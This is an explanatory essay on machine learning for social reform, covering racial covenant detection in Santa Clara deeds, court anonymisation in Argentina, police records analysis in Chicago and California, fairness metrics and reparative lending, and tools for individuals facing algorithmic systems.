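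California used to leave it to homeowners to request a covenant's removal, and Santa Clara County received only a handful of requests. A 2021 law, Assembly Bill 1466, requires all 58 counties to find and redact unlawful clauses while keeping the original documents. A county lawyer has to review each redaction. Santa Clara County has 84 million pages of records, which would take one person about 160 years to read nonstop at a page a minute.

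Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, describe how researchers at Stanford and Princeton worked with the county on 5.2 million of these pages, nearly all from before 1980. Deeds are public records, but California law requires counties to charge for copies, and buying these would have cost more than $13 million. The county supplied the scans under an agreement that left it the owner. A page then goes through six steps:

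1. **Text recognition.** A program turns the scanned image into text, with errors such as "Caucian" for "Caucasian".
2. **Detection.** A language model answers yes or no to whether the page contains a racial covenant, and copies out the passage.
3. **Threshold.** The model gives each answer a raw score, and its confidence in "yes" is e^*yes*/(e^*yes* + e^*no*). The system keeps pages with at least 75% confidence, which requires "yes" to lead by about 1.1.
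4. **Highlighting.** The model's copy may differ slightly from the page, so a program finds the closest match and draws a box around it on the image.
5. **Location.** Old deeds refer to a map by its name, book and page. Another language model extracts this reference, and a program looks it up in the county surveyor's records. This located 79% of the properties to within several blocks.
6. **Legal review.** The recorder's staff check the page and send it to the county's lawyers, who approve, correct or reject the redaction.

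For the detection step, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a fairly small open model that anyone can download and train further. They labelled 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and other American counties, trained the model on about 80% of them, and tested it on 739 others.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% | 28.9% |
| Keyword search that allows misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% | 2.2% |
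| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% | 99.4% | 0% |

The false positive rate is the share of pages *without* a covenant that a method wrongly flags. Keyword search has a high rate partly because "white" is also a surname and part of street names, and because a misread word can contain a racial term. Its precision on the test pages is still high because about 70% of them contain covenants, but fewer than 2 in 1,000 pages in the whole collection do. At the same false positive rate, keyword search would flag about 1.5 million pages without a covenant and at most about 10,000 with one, so its precision would fall below 1%. The true precision would probably be higher, since the researchers deliberately included difficult pages in the labelled set.

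A perfect score on the test doesn't guarantee good results on the full collection either. Only about 220 test pages had no covenant, and a model that wrongly flags 1% of such pages would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting all of them right. On 5.2 million pages, it would wrongly flag about 52,000.

The researchers therefore checked the results of the full run and found a kind of error that the test had missed. The model had flagged some deeds from the 1970s as covenants, although they cite the Fair Housing Act and *forbid* racial discrimination. None of the Santa Clara test pages was recent enough to include such a clause. More than 90% of these errors had a confidence below 75%, so the threshold removed most of them. In a random sample of 200 pages from the final results, two were wrong, which puts precision at about 99%.

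The evidence on recall is weaker because the researchers found most of their labelled covenants by searching for obvious racial terms or checking what earlier versions of the model had flagged. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the model finds unusually worded covenants. In 1927, for example, Michigan's highest court read a covenant against buyers who "would be injurious to the locality" as a ban on Black people. Reading a random sample of the pages the model rejected would give a fairer estimate of recall, but covenants are so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

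### What it cost

Renting computers to run the fine-tuned model on all 5.2 million pages cost $258. Surani and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5 would have cost $13,634 and GPT-4 Turbo $47,944 at 2024 prices. One person reading a page a minute would need 86,667 hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at California's minimum wage.

The $258 appears to exclude text recognition, which took 215 hours on four graphics processors. If $258 paid for one processor for six days, the price was about $1.79 an hour, and text recognition would have added about $1,540. The researchers' salaries, the labelling and the lawyers' time were further costs. The saving is still very large, and other counties can also save money because the researchers are releasing the model. Los Angeles County, by comparison, hired a private firm for $8 million to do the work over seven years.

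### What redaction changes

Redacting a covenant gives nobody a new legal right, but it spares buyers from signing a document that insults them or their neighbours. It might also remove a signal about who is welcome. The legal scholars Richard Brooks and Carol Rose argue that covenants remained such a signal after the 1948 court ruling, and Brooks estimated from Chicago data that their effects outlasted it. But those effects date from the mid-twentieth century, and there is no evidence that redacting a clause now changes who moves into a street.

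Some critics would rather spend the money on housing. Their objection is weaker because the model makes it cheap to search for covenants, although lawyers still have to review every clause. The lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 covenants by the time the researchers published their results.

Rose's other objection to mass redaction is that it resembles Stalin deleting a rival from history. The law addresses this objection by requiring counties to keep the originals, which Santa Clara is using to build a historical register. That register may well be more valuable than the redactions, and it would be hard to compile from homeowners' requests.

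The register suggests that covenants covered about one in four homes in the county in 1950. The model found about 7,500 deeds with covenants, but a single document could cover a whole neighbourhood, as one did for 196 homes in Palo Alto. To count properties, Surani and colleagues added 18,871 lots under neighbourhood-wide covenants, 5,354 under covenants on several lots and 5,612 under covenants on one. Removing 5,315 duplicates left 24,522 lots, compared with 92,315 homes in the county that year. The estimate compares lots with homes, and some lots may have stayed empty while others held several flats. Surani and colleagues think the true share was probably higher.

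The register also shows that ten developers were responsible for about a third of the covenants. The city of San Jose owned a cemetery that sold burial plots only for white people, which complicates the usual account of covenants as private discrimination. One developer, Joseph Eichler, refused to use covenants, so the others probably had some choice. Findings like these could support reparative housing rules, which would take past exclusion into account, but the project itself provides only the historical evidence.

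Automation has a drawback here too. In Minneapolis, thousands of volunteers learned about their city's history by reading deeds for a project called Mapping Prejudice. Surani and colleagues accept that using a model takes away some of this experience, and offer an interactive map for people to explore instead.

### AymurAI and the courts

AymurAI helps courts open records of their current work, whereas Santa Clara's records concern officials and developers who are mostly dead. Courts in Latin America publish little about gender-based violence and often don't record even the victim's gender, according to *When data makes a difference* (2025), an article from KTH, the Swedish university where one of the project's researchers works. DataGénero, an Argentine feminist organisation, built the tool with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires. *Doing the Feminist Work in AI* (Feldfeber and Ciolfi Felice,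 2025) presents its development as an alternative to AI that large corporations control. The paper won a best-paper award at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

The University of Oxford's *Argentina*, part of an atlas of AI in criminal justice, describes how a court uses AymurAI on a typical morning. A staff member loads the rulings the judge signed the day before. The tool marks names, addresses and other identifying details, and suggests a neutral label to replace each one. The staff member accepts or rejects each suggestion and looks for details the tool missed, since publishing one could have serious consequences. AymurAI also extracts facts for a public dataset, such as the date, the offence and the relationship between the accused and the complainant.

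DataGénero has published test results for both tasks, including the F1 score, which combines precision *p* and recall *r* as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*) and is low if either is low. The extraction model, described in DataGénero's *flair-ner-spanish-judicial*, was trained on 1,200 rulings and has an average F1 of 0.73. It scores 0.96 on the date of a ruling but only 0.54 on the label for gender-based violence, the project's main subject. Precision on that label is 49% and recall is 59%, so about half of what the model marks is wrong, and it misses about four in ten of the passages it should mark. A clerk who knows the case can correct these errors quickly, but a dataset built without such checks would be misleading.

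The anonymising model does better, with an average F1 of 0.89. According to DataGénero's *anonymizer-beto-cased-flair*, it finds 97% of names, 85% of addresses and 72% of other locations. These rates are still too low for publication without review, because one missed name can identify a victim.

Both models were trained on a single court's rulings, and DataGénero warns that they may not work well elsewhere. When DataGénero published these descriptions, only Criminal Court 10 was using the tool. Courts in seven of Argentina's 23 provinces now use it, according to the University of Oxford, and KTH reports that prosecutors in Costa Rica do too. The models need to be tested on rulings from each of these places.

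The courts control the data. AymurAI runs on their computers, sends nothing over the internet and doesn't use a large language model, so no technology company receives the files. Yasmín Quiroga, a co-founder of DataGénero, is the secretary of the first court, so the feminists who wanted the data also had an ally inside it. The court had followed an open-data policy since 2016, which made it an unusually willing partner.

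This arrangement leaves some power with the judges. AymurAI focuses on cases that judges have identified as gender-based violence, so it can miss cases they failed to recognise. A court that doesn't want to publish its rulings can also decline to install it.

### Police complaints and police files

In Chicago, outsiders used machine learning to avoid relying on the police's own categories for complaints against officers. The police give each complaint one main category, so they may record an allegation of sexual misconduct during a search only as an "improper search of person", and the sexual allegation disappears from public reports. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which analyses data for human rights organisations, explains this in *How Machine Learning Makes Visible Gender-Based Violence by Police* (2021).

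The Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation, won access to decades of complaints through lawsuits in 2014 and 2020, as HRDAG's *Scanning Documents to Uncover Police Violence* recounts. More than 200 volunteers then met weekly for five months to read complainants' accounts. They labelled over 4,000 of the 27,000 complaints filed between 2011 and 2015, according to the Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches*, and their labels were used to train a model named Judy. A model trained on the police categories would have learned to miss the allegations that those categories left out. At the volunteers' pace, reading all 27,000 complaints would have taken almost three years.

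The volunteers' categories included neglect, and Judy found 54 allegations of police misconduct in missing-person cases. Nieman Lab describes these allegations as a roadmap for the reporting that followed. The journalists Sarah Conway and Trina Reynolds-Tyler substantiated nearly all the types of allegation. HRDAG's *How Review of Police Data Verified Neglect of Missing Black Women* reports that the team also reviewed several dozen well-known cases. In 11 of them, the police had closed the missing-person case as "non-criminal" although a homicide case was open. In four, they had closed it before anyone found the person, and two of those four were Black girls who were later found murdered. These cases had already attracted publicity, so they can't show how common the failures were.

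The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024, and Chicago's mayor and members of the city council proposed a task force on missing women. The model only helped two reporters find 54 complaints. They then needed months of interviews and further records requests to turn those complaints into evidence that officials had to answer.

California's Police Records Access Project is much larger. A 2018 law made public files on serious police violence and some kinds of misconduct, and the project requested them from nearly 700 agencies. In August 2025 it published about 1.5 million pages, covering about 12,000 cases of force and more than 2,000 of misconduct, according to the Online News Association's *Police Records Access Project*.

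Large language models group the documents into cases, extract dates and types of incident, and help remove private details. Staff then compare the cases with three state databases to see what an agency has left out. These comparisons have uncovered thousands of cases that the agencies had not released, so machine learning also helps with access to records. HRDAG's *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files Available through New Searchable Database* explains that staff label samples by hand and publish an extracted fact only if its category meets a high standard of precision. They accept lower recall because a false statement about an officer could do real damage. In a related experiment on 227 documents, described in *DocETL* (2024), the project's engineers and journalists wrote the definition of "misconduct" that the model applied.

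### Building for an institution and against it

Projects done for an institution get records and users more easily. Santa Clara County had a legal duty to find covenants, staff to check them and lawyers to approve the changes. The Invisible Institute had to sue for its records and then persuade the public to care about them. But it could ask a question that the police did not want to answer, while state law had set the county's question.

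| Project | The tool works | People use it | Decisions change | Conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge risk tool | Predicts long detentions better than chance | Open to anyone, but no court relies on it | No known effect | No known effect |
| Racial covenants | About 99% precision in the full run | The county uses it to find covenants | Lawyers confirmed over 4,500 covenants for redaction | Not measured |
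| AymurAI | Good on names, weak on gender-based violence | Courts in seven Argentine provinces | Courts can publish more data; effect on policy not measured | Not measured |
| Chicago complaints | Found 54 relevant allegations | Two reporters built an investigation on them | City leaders proposed a task force | Not measured |
| California police files | Staff check samples against a precision standard | More than 8 million searches | The project credits its reporting with new laws and changes in police practice | Not measured |

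The two kinds of project overlap. The state of California helped pay for the police database, although many of its agencies resisted handing over files. AymurAI began with feminists who wanted courts to change, and one of them worked in a court. In both cases, outsiders found allies in government, and a law or policy already favoured disclosure.

Working inside an institution also makes it easier to study whether decisions change. In 2024, the A+ Alliance, which supports AymurAI, announced plans to observe and interview staff in two Buenos Aires criminal courts to learn whether the tool was changing how they handled open data. A public defender who searched the police database for a sheriff's deputy found that the deputy had taken part in a beating that led to a large settlement. Following defenders' cases like this one to their verdicts would show whether the records help defendants as well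 as reporters.

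## Changing what an allocation system aims at

Banks, employers, landlords and hospitals often use models to rank people when deciding who gets a loan, a job, a home or care. Designers can check whether the ranking treats groups alike. They can also change the model's objective, which sometimes matters more.

Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a widely used American health care program that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients face more barriers to treatment, so they tend to spend less on it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 17.7% of the patients selected for extra care were Black, and that correcting the bias would raise the share to 46.5%. The program could have predicted costs perfectly and still picked the wrong patients, so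 the direct remedy is to predict illness instead.

Loans are harder, because a lender that predicts repayment is predicting what it really wants to know.

### Three fairness metrics

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, *a* and *b*, apply to a bank for a loan. In group *a*, 600 would repay. In group *b*, only 300 would, because employers and lenders excluded their parents and grandparents and left them with less money to fall back on. Let *Y* = 1 mean that an applicant would repay, and *D* = 1 that the bank approves the loan. Three common fairness metrics then require the following:

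- Demographic parity: the bank approves the same share of each group, so P(*D* = 1 | *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *b*).
- Equal opportunity: it approves the same share of those who would repay, so P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *b*).
- Predictive parity: the same share of approved applicants repay, so P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *b*). This is equal precision.

With a perfect predictor, the bank would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else, which means 600 people in group *a* and 300 in group *b*. It could instead keep the total at 900 and approve 450 in each group, starting with those who would repay.

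| | Perfect predictor: *a* and *b* | 450 in each group: *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved (demographic parity) | 60% and 30% | 45% and 45% |
| Share of good applicants approved (equal opportunity) | 100% and 100% | 75% and 100% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay (predictive parity) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 67% |

The perfect predictor makes no mistakes, so it passes every test based on mistakes. But it also carries the full effect of past exclusion over to the next generation of borrowers. Of the three metrics, only demographic parity detects this. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American discrimination law, an approval rate below 80% of another group's is a warning sign, and here the figure is 50%.

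With an imperfect model, the metrics also conflict. Suppose the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default, in both groups. In group *a* it approves 480 good applicants and 40 bad ones, so its precision is 92%. In group *b* it approves 240 good applicants and 70 bad ones, so its precision is 77%. Carey and Wu explain that equal error rates like these must produce unequal precision unless the groups repay at the same rate or the model is perfect. The same conflict caused the long dispute over COMPAS, a score for criminal defendants. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its false positive rates differed by race, and other researchers correctly replied that it satisfied predictive parity.

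Demographic parity also has the weakness that a bank can satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other.

### When equal approval rates do harm

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models what happens to borrowers after they receive loans. It assumes that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and that defaulting removes 150.

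With the perfect predictor, 300 people in group *b* repay and the group gains 300 × 75 = 22,500 points. If the bank approves 450 people in the group, the additional 150 default and lose 150 × 150 = 22,500 points, so the group's total gain is zero. Group *a*'s gain also falls, from 45,000 points to 33,750, because the bank turns away 150 people who would have repaid. The gap between the two groups' gains therefore grows from 22,500 points to 33,750, although their approval rates are now equal.

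In Liu and colleagues' model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank usually requires a higher chance than that because it loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. A bank that simply maximises profit therefore never lowers a group's average score in the model, but it may lend to far fewer people than would benefit.

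They then ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case.

A more cautious bank does less damage partly because of the sizes of the groups. In the simulation, 18% of the population is Black and 82% is white. Suppose groups *b* and *a* have those shares and the bank must approve the same percentage of each. Once it has approved 30% of both, every 100 further loans go to 82 people in *a* who repay and 18 in *b* who default. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank gains 82 − 72 = 10 units on those 100 loans, so it continues until it has approved 60% of both groups. Group *b* then loses an average of 22.5 points per person.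 If a default costs ten times as much, the bank would lose 98 units on the same loans, so it stops at 30%. A rule meant to protect a minority can therefore make it profitable to lend to members of that minority who can't repay.

No fairness metric is safest in every situation. Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend less to the poorer group than it would if it only wanted profit. They also show that equal opportunity and demographic parity are both more likely to help that group if the bank underestimates how well its members repay, which is a realistic kind of bias.

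The model is deliberately simple. It covers one round of lending and only average scores, and it assumes that a refusal does no harm, although someone who can't get a bank loan may go to a more expensive lender. The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and a credit score is a poor measure of how someone's life is going. The model proves that equal approval can backfire, but it doesn't show how often.

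### Changing the loan

Liu and colleagues propose instead to choose the approvals that raise the poorer group's average score the most, as long as the bank's profit falls by less than an agreed amount. This does change the objective, but in the invented example it would approve the same 300 people as the perfect predictor. The other 700 can't repay this loan on these terms, so no way of choosing among them will help.

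The bank can change the loan terms, though. Suppose it offers 150 of those people a lower interest rate and the right to pause payments after losing a job, and 110 of them now repay. Group *b* gains 410 × 75 − 40 × 150 = 24,750 points, more than under the perfect predictor. If fewer than 100 of the 150 repaid, the group would do worse than before, so the new terms have to be much better than the old ones.

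*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) argues for changes of this kind. In the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, many minority and low-income borrowers in the United States used mortgage forbearance, which lets people postpone payments. Forbearance helped families keep some savings and pay off other urgent debts, and it reduced inequality. Building more affordable homes would act before anyone applies for a loan. Both policies cost money, which may be why fairness researchers have preferred to adjust the threshold.

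A policy that gives more weight to fairness can sometimes also be better for the lender. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when this happens, extending the 2018 model to applicants who return after the first loan has changed their scores. If the rule never lowers any group's approval rate, the main condition is about borrowers in the disadvantaged group on whom the lender would just break even. On average, lending to them must make them cheaper to serve next time than refusing them would. For example, if a lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, the 2018 figures imply that a borrower at that point can expect to gain 0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 150 = 30 points, and may well return as a better customer. If the rule equalises the groups partly by refusing more people in the advantaged one, the lender's gain on one group must also exceed its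 loss on the other.

They also warn that a lender's accuracy can improve because borrowers have become less able to repay, since correct refusals count as successes and refusing these borrowers is an easy decision. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that anyone is better off. These results, like the earlier ones, come from theory and simulations on credit-score data, and nobody has yet followed real borrowers under two such policies.

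### Effects on welfare and power

Most fairness metrics take the decision-maker's aim for granted, which Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe criticised in 2021. As *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises their argument, an algorithm that is fair to people of equal "merit" can reinforce inequality, because the decision-maker's objective defines merit. In the loan example, merit means being likely to repay this bank on its terms. Kasy and Abebe propose two other questions, about how the algorithm affects inequality and who has the power to set its aim.

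The first can be written as a sum in which each point gained in group *a* counts as 1 and each point gained in group *b* counts as *k*, where *k* is larger the more one cares about the poorer group. The perfect predictor gives 45,000 + 22,500*k*. Approving 450 in each group gives 33,750, whatever *k* is. So nobody who wants higher credit scores for either group should prefer equal approvals here, even if they care only about group *b*. The better loan gives 45,000 + 24,750*k*, which beats both.

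A bank that maximises profit in effect gives the borrowers' points no weight. Writing the weights down makes that choice visible, so people can argue about who should make it. A tenants' union can let its members choose the weights by comparing cases, but a bank's customers have no such vote.

*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critical works, reports related complaints. Ben Green and Lily Hu object that equalizing a tool's error rates doesn't settle whether its purpose, such as helping decide who goes to prison, is just. Shira Mitchell and colleagues point out that standard models assume refusing a loan is equally harmful to everyone who would repay it. A refusal probably matters more to someone with no savings and no relatives to borrow from.

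Welfare is hard to measure in practice because doing so requires knowing what a decision *causes*, and a bank usually sees only what happens to the people it approves. An approval rate is much easier to check. A regulator might reasonably want to verify the approval rate every month and occasionally study what became of the applicants.

### Reparative algorithms

All the rules so far start from the applicants as they are today. A reparative algorithm is a decision rule meant to redress a past wrong as well as treat people alike now. Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed "algorithmic reparation" in 2021, combining intersectionality with the idea that institutions owe something for the harm they have done. They also called for changing institutions' incentives and who holds power in them, and did not expect code to achieve reparation alone.

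In *Beyond Fairness*, Lohia and colleagues (2022) worked out what the idea might mean for American mortgages. In 2019 the median white household had a net worth of about $184,000, compared with $23,000 for the median Black household. Lenders treat a small down payment as a fact about the applicant, although racial covenants and government policy helped to produce it.

In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded city neighbourhoods from A to D by lending risk, and gave D to Black and immigrant areas. The researchers first compared D-grade neighbourhoods with similar ones nearby. In the 1940s the ten-year return on buying a home was 16 to 20 percentage points lower in the D-grade areas. The gap closed after the Fair Housing Act of 1968 but reopened after the foreclosure crisis of 2008, and by 2016 it was about as wide as before the Act. The comparison is suggestive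 rather than conclusive, because the grades may reflect decline already under way and old census data leave out much that could matter.

The second study put a price on a remedy:

1. The researchers trained a simple classifier on mortgage applications from 2020 to predict who gets a loan at a good ("prime") interest rate. They left out race and gender, as lenders usually must.
2. They found the Black applicants whom the model refused.
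3. For each one, they looked for the smallest change in down payment or monthly debt that would turn the refusal into an approval.
4. They converted the changes into dollars. If someone wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home and the model would accept a loan of 80%, the price is $5,000.

For conventional mortgages, the model refused 41,830 Black applicants, and financial help could reverse the decision for 39,028 of them. This would take $891 million in down payments plus $3.6 million a month towards debts. According to So and colleagues, the average was $41,256 for help with a down payment and $205 a month for help with debts. Dividing the totals by these averages suggests that about 21,600 people needed help with down payments and about 17,500 with debts. Federally insured mortgages require such small down payments that only help with debts made a difference, at an average of $578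 a month.

The same method can test an existing programme. Evanston, a city near Chicago, offered $25,000 for housing to Black residents who had lived there, or whose ancestors had, between 1919 and the late 1960s. In Cook County, which includes Evanston, the model rejected 1,843 Black applicants for conventional loans, and $25,000 towards the down payment would have been enough to get only 500 of them (27.1%) approved. For federally insured loans, spending the money on debts over two years would have been enough to get about two-thirds of the rejected applicants approved. A city council could act on this straight away by raising the grant or letting people spend it on debts.

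This design avoids the problem in the loan example. It leaves the approval rule unchanged and gives applicants money, so they meet the lender's standard with more of their own wealth in the house and less debt, without causing anyone else to be refused. But the data contain no credit scores, real lenders use different models, and the estimate leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. The design also considers only approval, although a family has to keep up the payments for decades. The system is useful for policy calculations, but no lender or city is known to have run it on real applicants.

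### Merit, individual fairness and race

Critics object to taking group history into account at all, partly on grounds of merit. Under equal approvals, the bank refuses 150 people in group *a* who did nothing wrong and would have repaid. This is a strong objection to equal approvals, and it holds even though the bank defined merit, because those people still lose a loan. It is much weaker against grants and better loans, which take no approval away from anyone. Taxpayers do pay for the grants, but they also pay for other public debts they did not personally incur.

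Another objection comes from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. But someone has to decide who counts as similar. Two applicants with $10,000 in savings look identical to a lender, even if only one of their families was free to buy a home in 1950. Still, a rule based on race alone will help some rich Black applicants and no poor white ones. Evanston's rule is narrower because it also depends on residence, which ties the payment to the city's conduct.

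In *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, So and D'Ignazio (2023) modelled special purpose credit programmes, which lend on easier terms to people whom ordinary lending has underserved. They estimate that programmes open to people by race, if available nationwide, would be two to three times as effective as the existing kinds at closing the racial gap in housing wealth. A race-neutral programme for everyone with little wealth might do more to reduce poverty.

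Some people on the left also worry that sorting applicants by race treats race as a natural fact. So and colleagues share this worry and stress that societies create racial categories, but they use the categories because nobody could measure the disparity without them. That seems right for research. For deciding who gets what, evidence of the harm itself is a better criterion where people can produce it, though families who suffered exclusion may have few documents to prove it.

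### The law in 2026

American law distinguishes between a rule that openly treats people differently by race and a neutral rule that happens to hurt one group more.

Liu and colleagues noted that separate thresholds for each group, which use race openly, might face legal challenges. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, looked for a stronger legal basis in court cases about government contracts, where the size of a correction should match the size of the past discrimination. Suppose a study showed that a bank's own past refusals explained 100 of the 300 missing good borrowers in group *b*. The bank could then try to justify a correction of that size, but not one that made approvals equal. Ho and Xiang wrote before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. Those cases concerned universities, but they make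 any rule that adds points for race harder to defend.

The legal doctrine of "disparate impact" covers neutral rules with unequal effects. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that under the Fair Housing Act, a practice with an unjustified discriminatory effect can be unlawful regardless of intent. The housing department wrote this doctrine into a rule in 2013, and the Supreme Court accepted it in 2015. In 2026 the department proposed to rescind its rule, according to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026). Rescinding the rule would not overturn the Court's decision but would probably leave more enforcement to private lawsuits.

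Such suits can change a system. Black and Hispanic renters, many with federal housing vouchers, alleged that SafeRent's screening scores disproportionately shut them out. The company settled in 2024 for $2.275 million and modified its algorithm. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) also records a failed suit against CoreLogic over a tool that screens tenants' criminal records.

For a designer in the United States, the legally safer routes are to predict the right outcome, improve the loan itself, or base help on wealth, place or documented harm. Setting a different threshold for each race carries the most legal risk, and the loan example suggests it may not be the most helpful route.

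### Why subgroup metrics are too narrow

A lender could approve 70% of Black men and white women, and 30% of Black women and white men. With equal numbers in each group, the approval rate would be 50% for each race and each gender. Only a comparison of all four subgroups would reveal the disparity. This comparison is a test of what researchers call intersectional subgroup fairness, and it is clearly worth doing.

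Comparing approval rates across combinations of demographic categories soon requires more data than most systems have. Six racial categories, three genders, two categories for disability and five age bands make 180 subgroups. With 10,000 applicants, these subgroups average about 56 people, and many will be smaller. An approval rate measured on 56 people can easily be off by 13 percentage points.

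The deeper criticism is that this is a thin version of intersectionality. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, build on Youjin Kong, who identified three problems:

- Metrics compare attributes such as race and gender, and divert attention from racism and sexism.
- Without an account of oppression, the choice of subgroups is arbitrary. Nothing in the formula explains why disability should count and left-handedness should not.
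- Metrics cover only how a system distributes things, and injustice is also about who gives the orders and who has to obey them.

Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues reviewed 30 papers and found that most reduced intersectionality to optimising such metrics and did not discuss power.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why the third problem matters. The authorities wrongly pursued 26,000 families for fraud, and families with dual nationality suffered disproportionately. Equal error rates would have spread the false accusations more evenly, but would not have given any family a way to contest one.

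Vethman and colleagues wanted to tell engineers what to do instead. They searched two conferences on AI ethics, selected 63 papers and sorted 206 recommendations into five themes: work with other disciplines, reflect on their own position, let communities co-own the process, analyse who holds power, and be critical of data and metrics. The last theme includes a "zero question", whether AI suits the problem at all. Much of this repeats the advice of participatory design, and the paper doesn't test whether following the recommendations makes systems fairer.

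In *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, Turcios, Smith and colleagues (2025) give guidelines for judging a project's methods and apply them to three published studies, finding gaps in all three. One criterion is whether a project has simplified people's identities for the sake of computation. One of the studies dealt with a shortage of data by using patterns from white women and Black men to improve predictions for Black women. This is sensible statistics, but it assumes that Black women's situation is roughly a mixture of the other two, which Crenshaw denied when she coined the term "intersectionality". Some of the criteria are easier to meet on paper than in practice. For example, researchers are expected to discuss intersectionality throughout a paper rather than only in the introduction, but this has little to do with how a system treats people such as loan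 applicants.

Vethman and colleagues also discussed their recommendations with 27 people who had worked on AI projects, at a workshop hosted by a Dutch research institute. The participants valued the advice, but some feared they didn't know enough to follow it. They also expected their workplaces to limit how far AI experts could question a project's goal or propose a non-technological alternative.

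## Tools for people inside systems that others own

A system may set an Uber driver's pay, rank a job applicant or decide how many hours of state-funded care someone gets. Unlike an engineer who doubts a project's goal, these people usually can't raise the matter at work, but they can use tools of their own. An assistant acts for one person, an audit pools the records of a group, and in algorithmic collective action many users agree to change the data they give a system.

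### An assistant for one person

In 2021 management researchers Gerald Kane, Amber Young, Ann Majchrzak and Sam Ransbotham proposed an "emancipatory assistant", a machine-learning system that would represent one person in dealings with much larger systems. Grant (2021), in *Avoiding an Oppressive Future of Machine Learning*, summarises their paper of the same name. The researchers imagine a future called Informania, where systems optimise results for millions or billions of users and give little weight to any one of them, even if nobody intends this.

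Kane and his co-authors think machine learning is oppressive by nature, unlike rule-based software. They give four reasons:

- It optimises an outcome that usually benefits the platform more than the user.
- It learns from data that may reflect past bias.
- People find it hard to understand.
- It typically takes no account of users' feedback.

The assistant is the basic model altered to serve the emancipation of its user, defined as a state where neither side has more power than the other. It would tell a job site that its user wants a new career, so that the site stops inferring the user's wishes from past jobs. It would warn a home buyer where the lender's interests differ from the buyer's, and help the buyer present the facts that earn a better price. It would share more about its user with a spouse than with an employer, and suggest news articles unlike the ones the user has already clicked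 on.

The procedure comes from Paulo Freire, who wanted teachers to work through problems with their students. The assistant would first help its user work out what they really want, and then give the platform a way to include those wishes in its objective. Kane and his co-authors emphasise that Freire wanted the oppressed and their oppressors to learn together, rather than for one to overthrow the other. But if a lender earns more from borrowers who don't know what to ask for, it has little reason to act on the wishes an assistant passes on. Kane and his co-authors expect Informania to dominate at first and power to even out later, with a certification body and audit committees to check that assistants are trustworthy.

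### Whether machine learning is oppressive by nature

Shoshana Zuboff, whom Grant quotes for contrast, blames capitalism rather than technology for subjugation. The projects described earlier support her on this point, because none of the four faults appears in all of them. A tenants' union can choose an objective that profits nobody. Chicago's volunteers wrote labels for what the police categories had hidden. A nearest-neighbour classifier can show the past cases behind a decision, and the feminicide researchers collected feedback every week.

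Software that doesn't use machine learning can also have these faults. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people challenged cuts to their budgets, the state claimed the formula was a trade secret. That claim by the state's lawyers made the formula opaque, although a formula is about as easy to understand as software gets.

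The four reasons also concern individuals, while most philosophers treat oppression as something that happens to groups. For example, someone with unusual taste in music gets poor recommendations because the system suits the majority. By Frye's test this is not oppression, because it is a single barrier and oppression requires a network of related barriers.

A weaker version of the claim is right. A model trained for overall accuracy neglects small groups by default. The union's classifier, for example, could neglect complaints in Spanish. Someone has to notice this and pay to fix it, and the companies that own the largest models often have no reason to. But the emancipatory assistant is also a machine-learning system, so its inventors can't believe that the faults are beyond repair.

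### Whether helping individuals helps the group

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 flats. Fifty belong to a group that the landlord's screening scores mark down, and only five of them get a flat. Ten of the 50 then start using an assistant that presents their records well, and four of those ten get flats. If they displace four members of their own group who had no assistant, the group still has five flats. If they displace other applicants, it has up to nine. If all 100 applicants use an assistant, the ranking may barely change, because everyone's application has improved.

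An assistant is more likely to help a whole group when one person's gain takes nothing from anyone else, such as when it finds benefits that people are entitled to but haven't claimed. It also has to reach the people who need it most. Grant cites a survey in Norway in which the least educated were the least aware of algorithms, and worries that assistants would serve a privileged few. A union could give assistants to its members for free, but assistants sold by subscription would probably widen the gap between those few and everyone else.

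An assistant that sees only one person's records can't show that a problem is widespread. A driver who learns that Uber kept half of one fare can't tell whether that ride was unusual.

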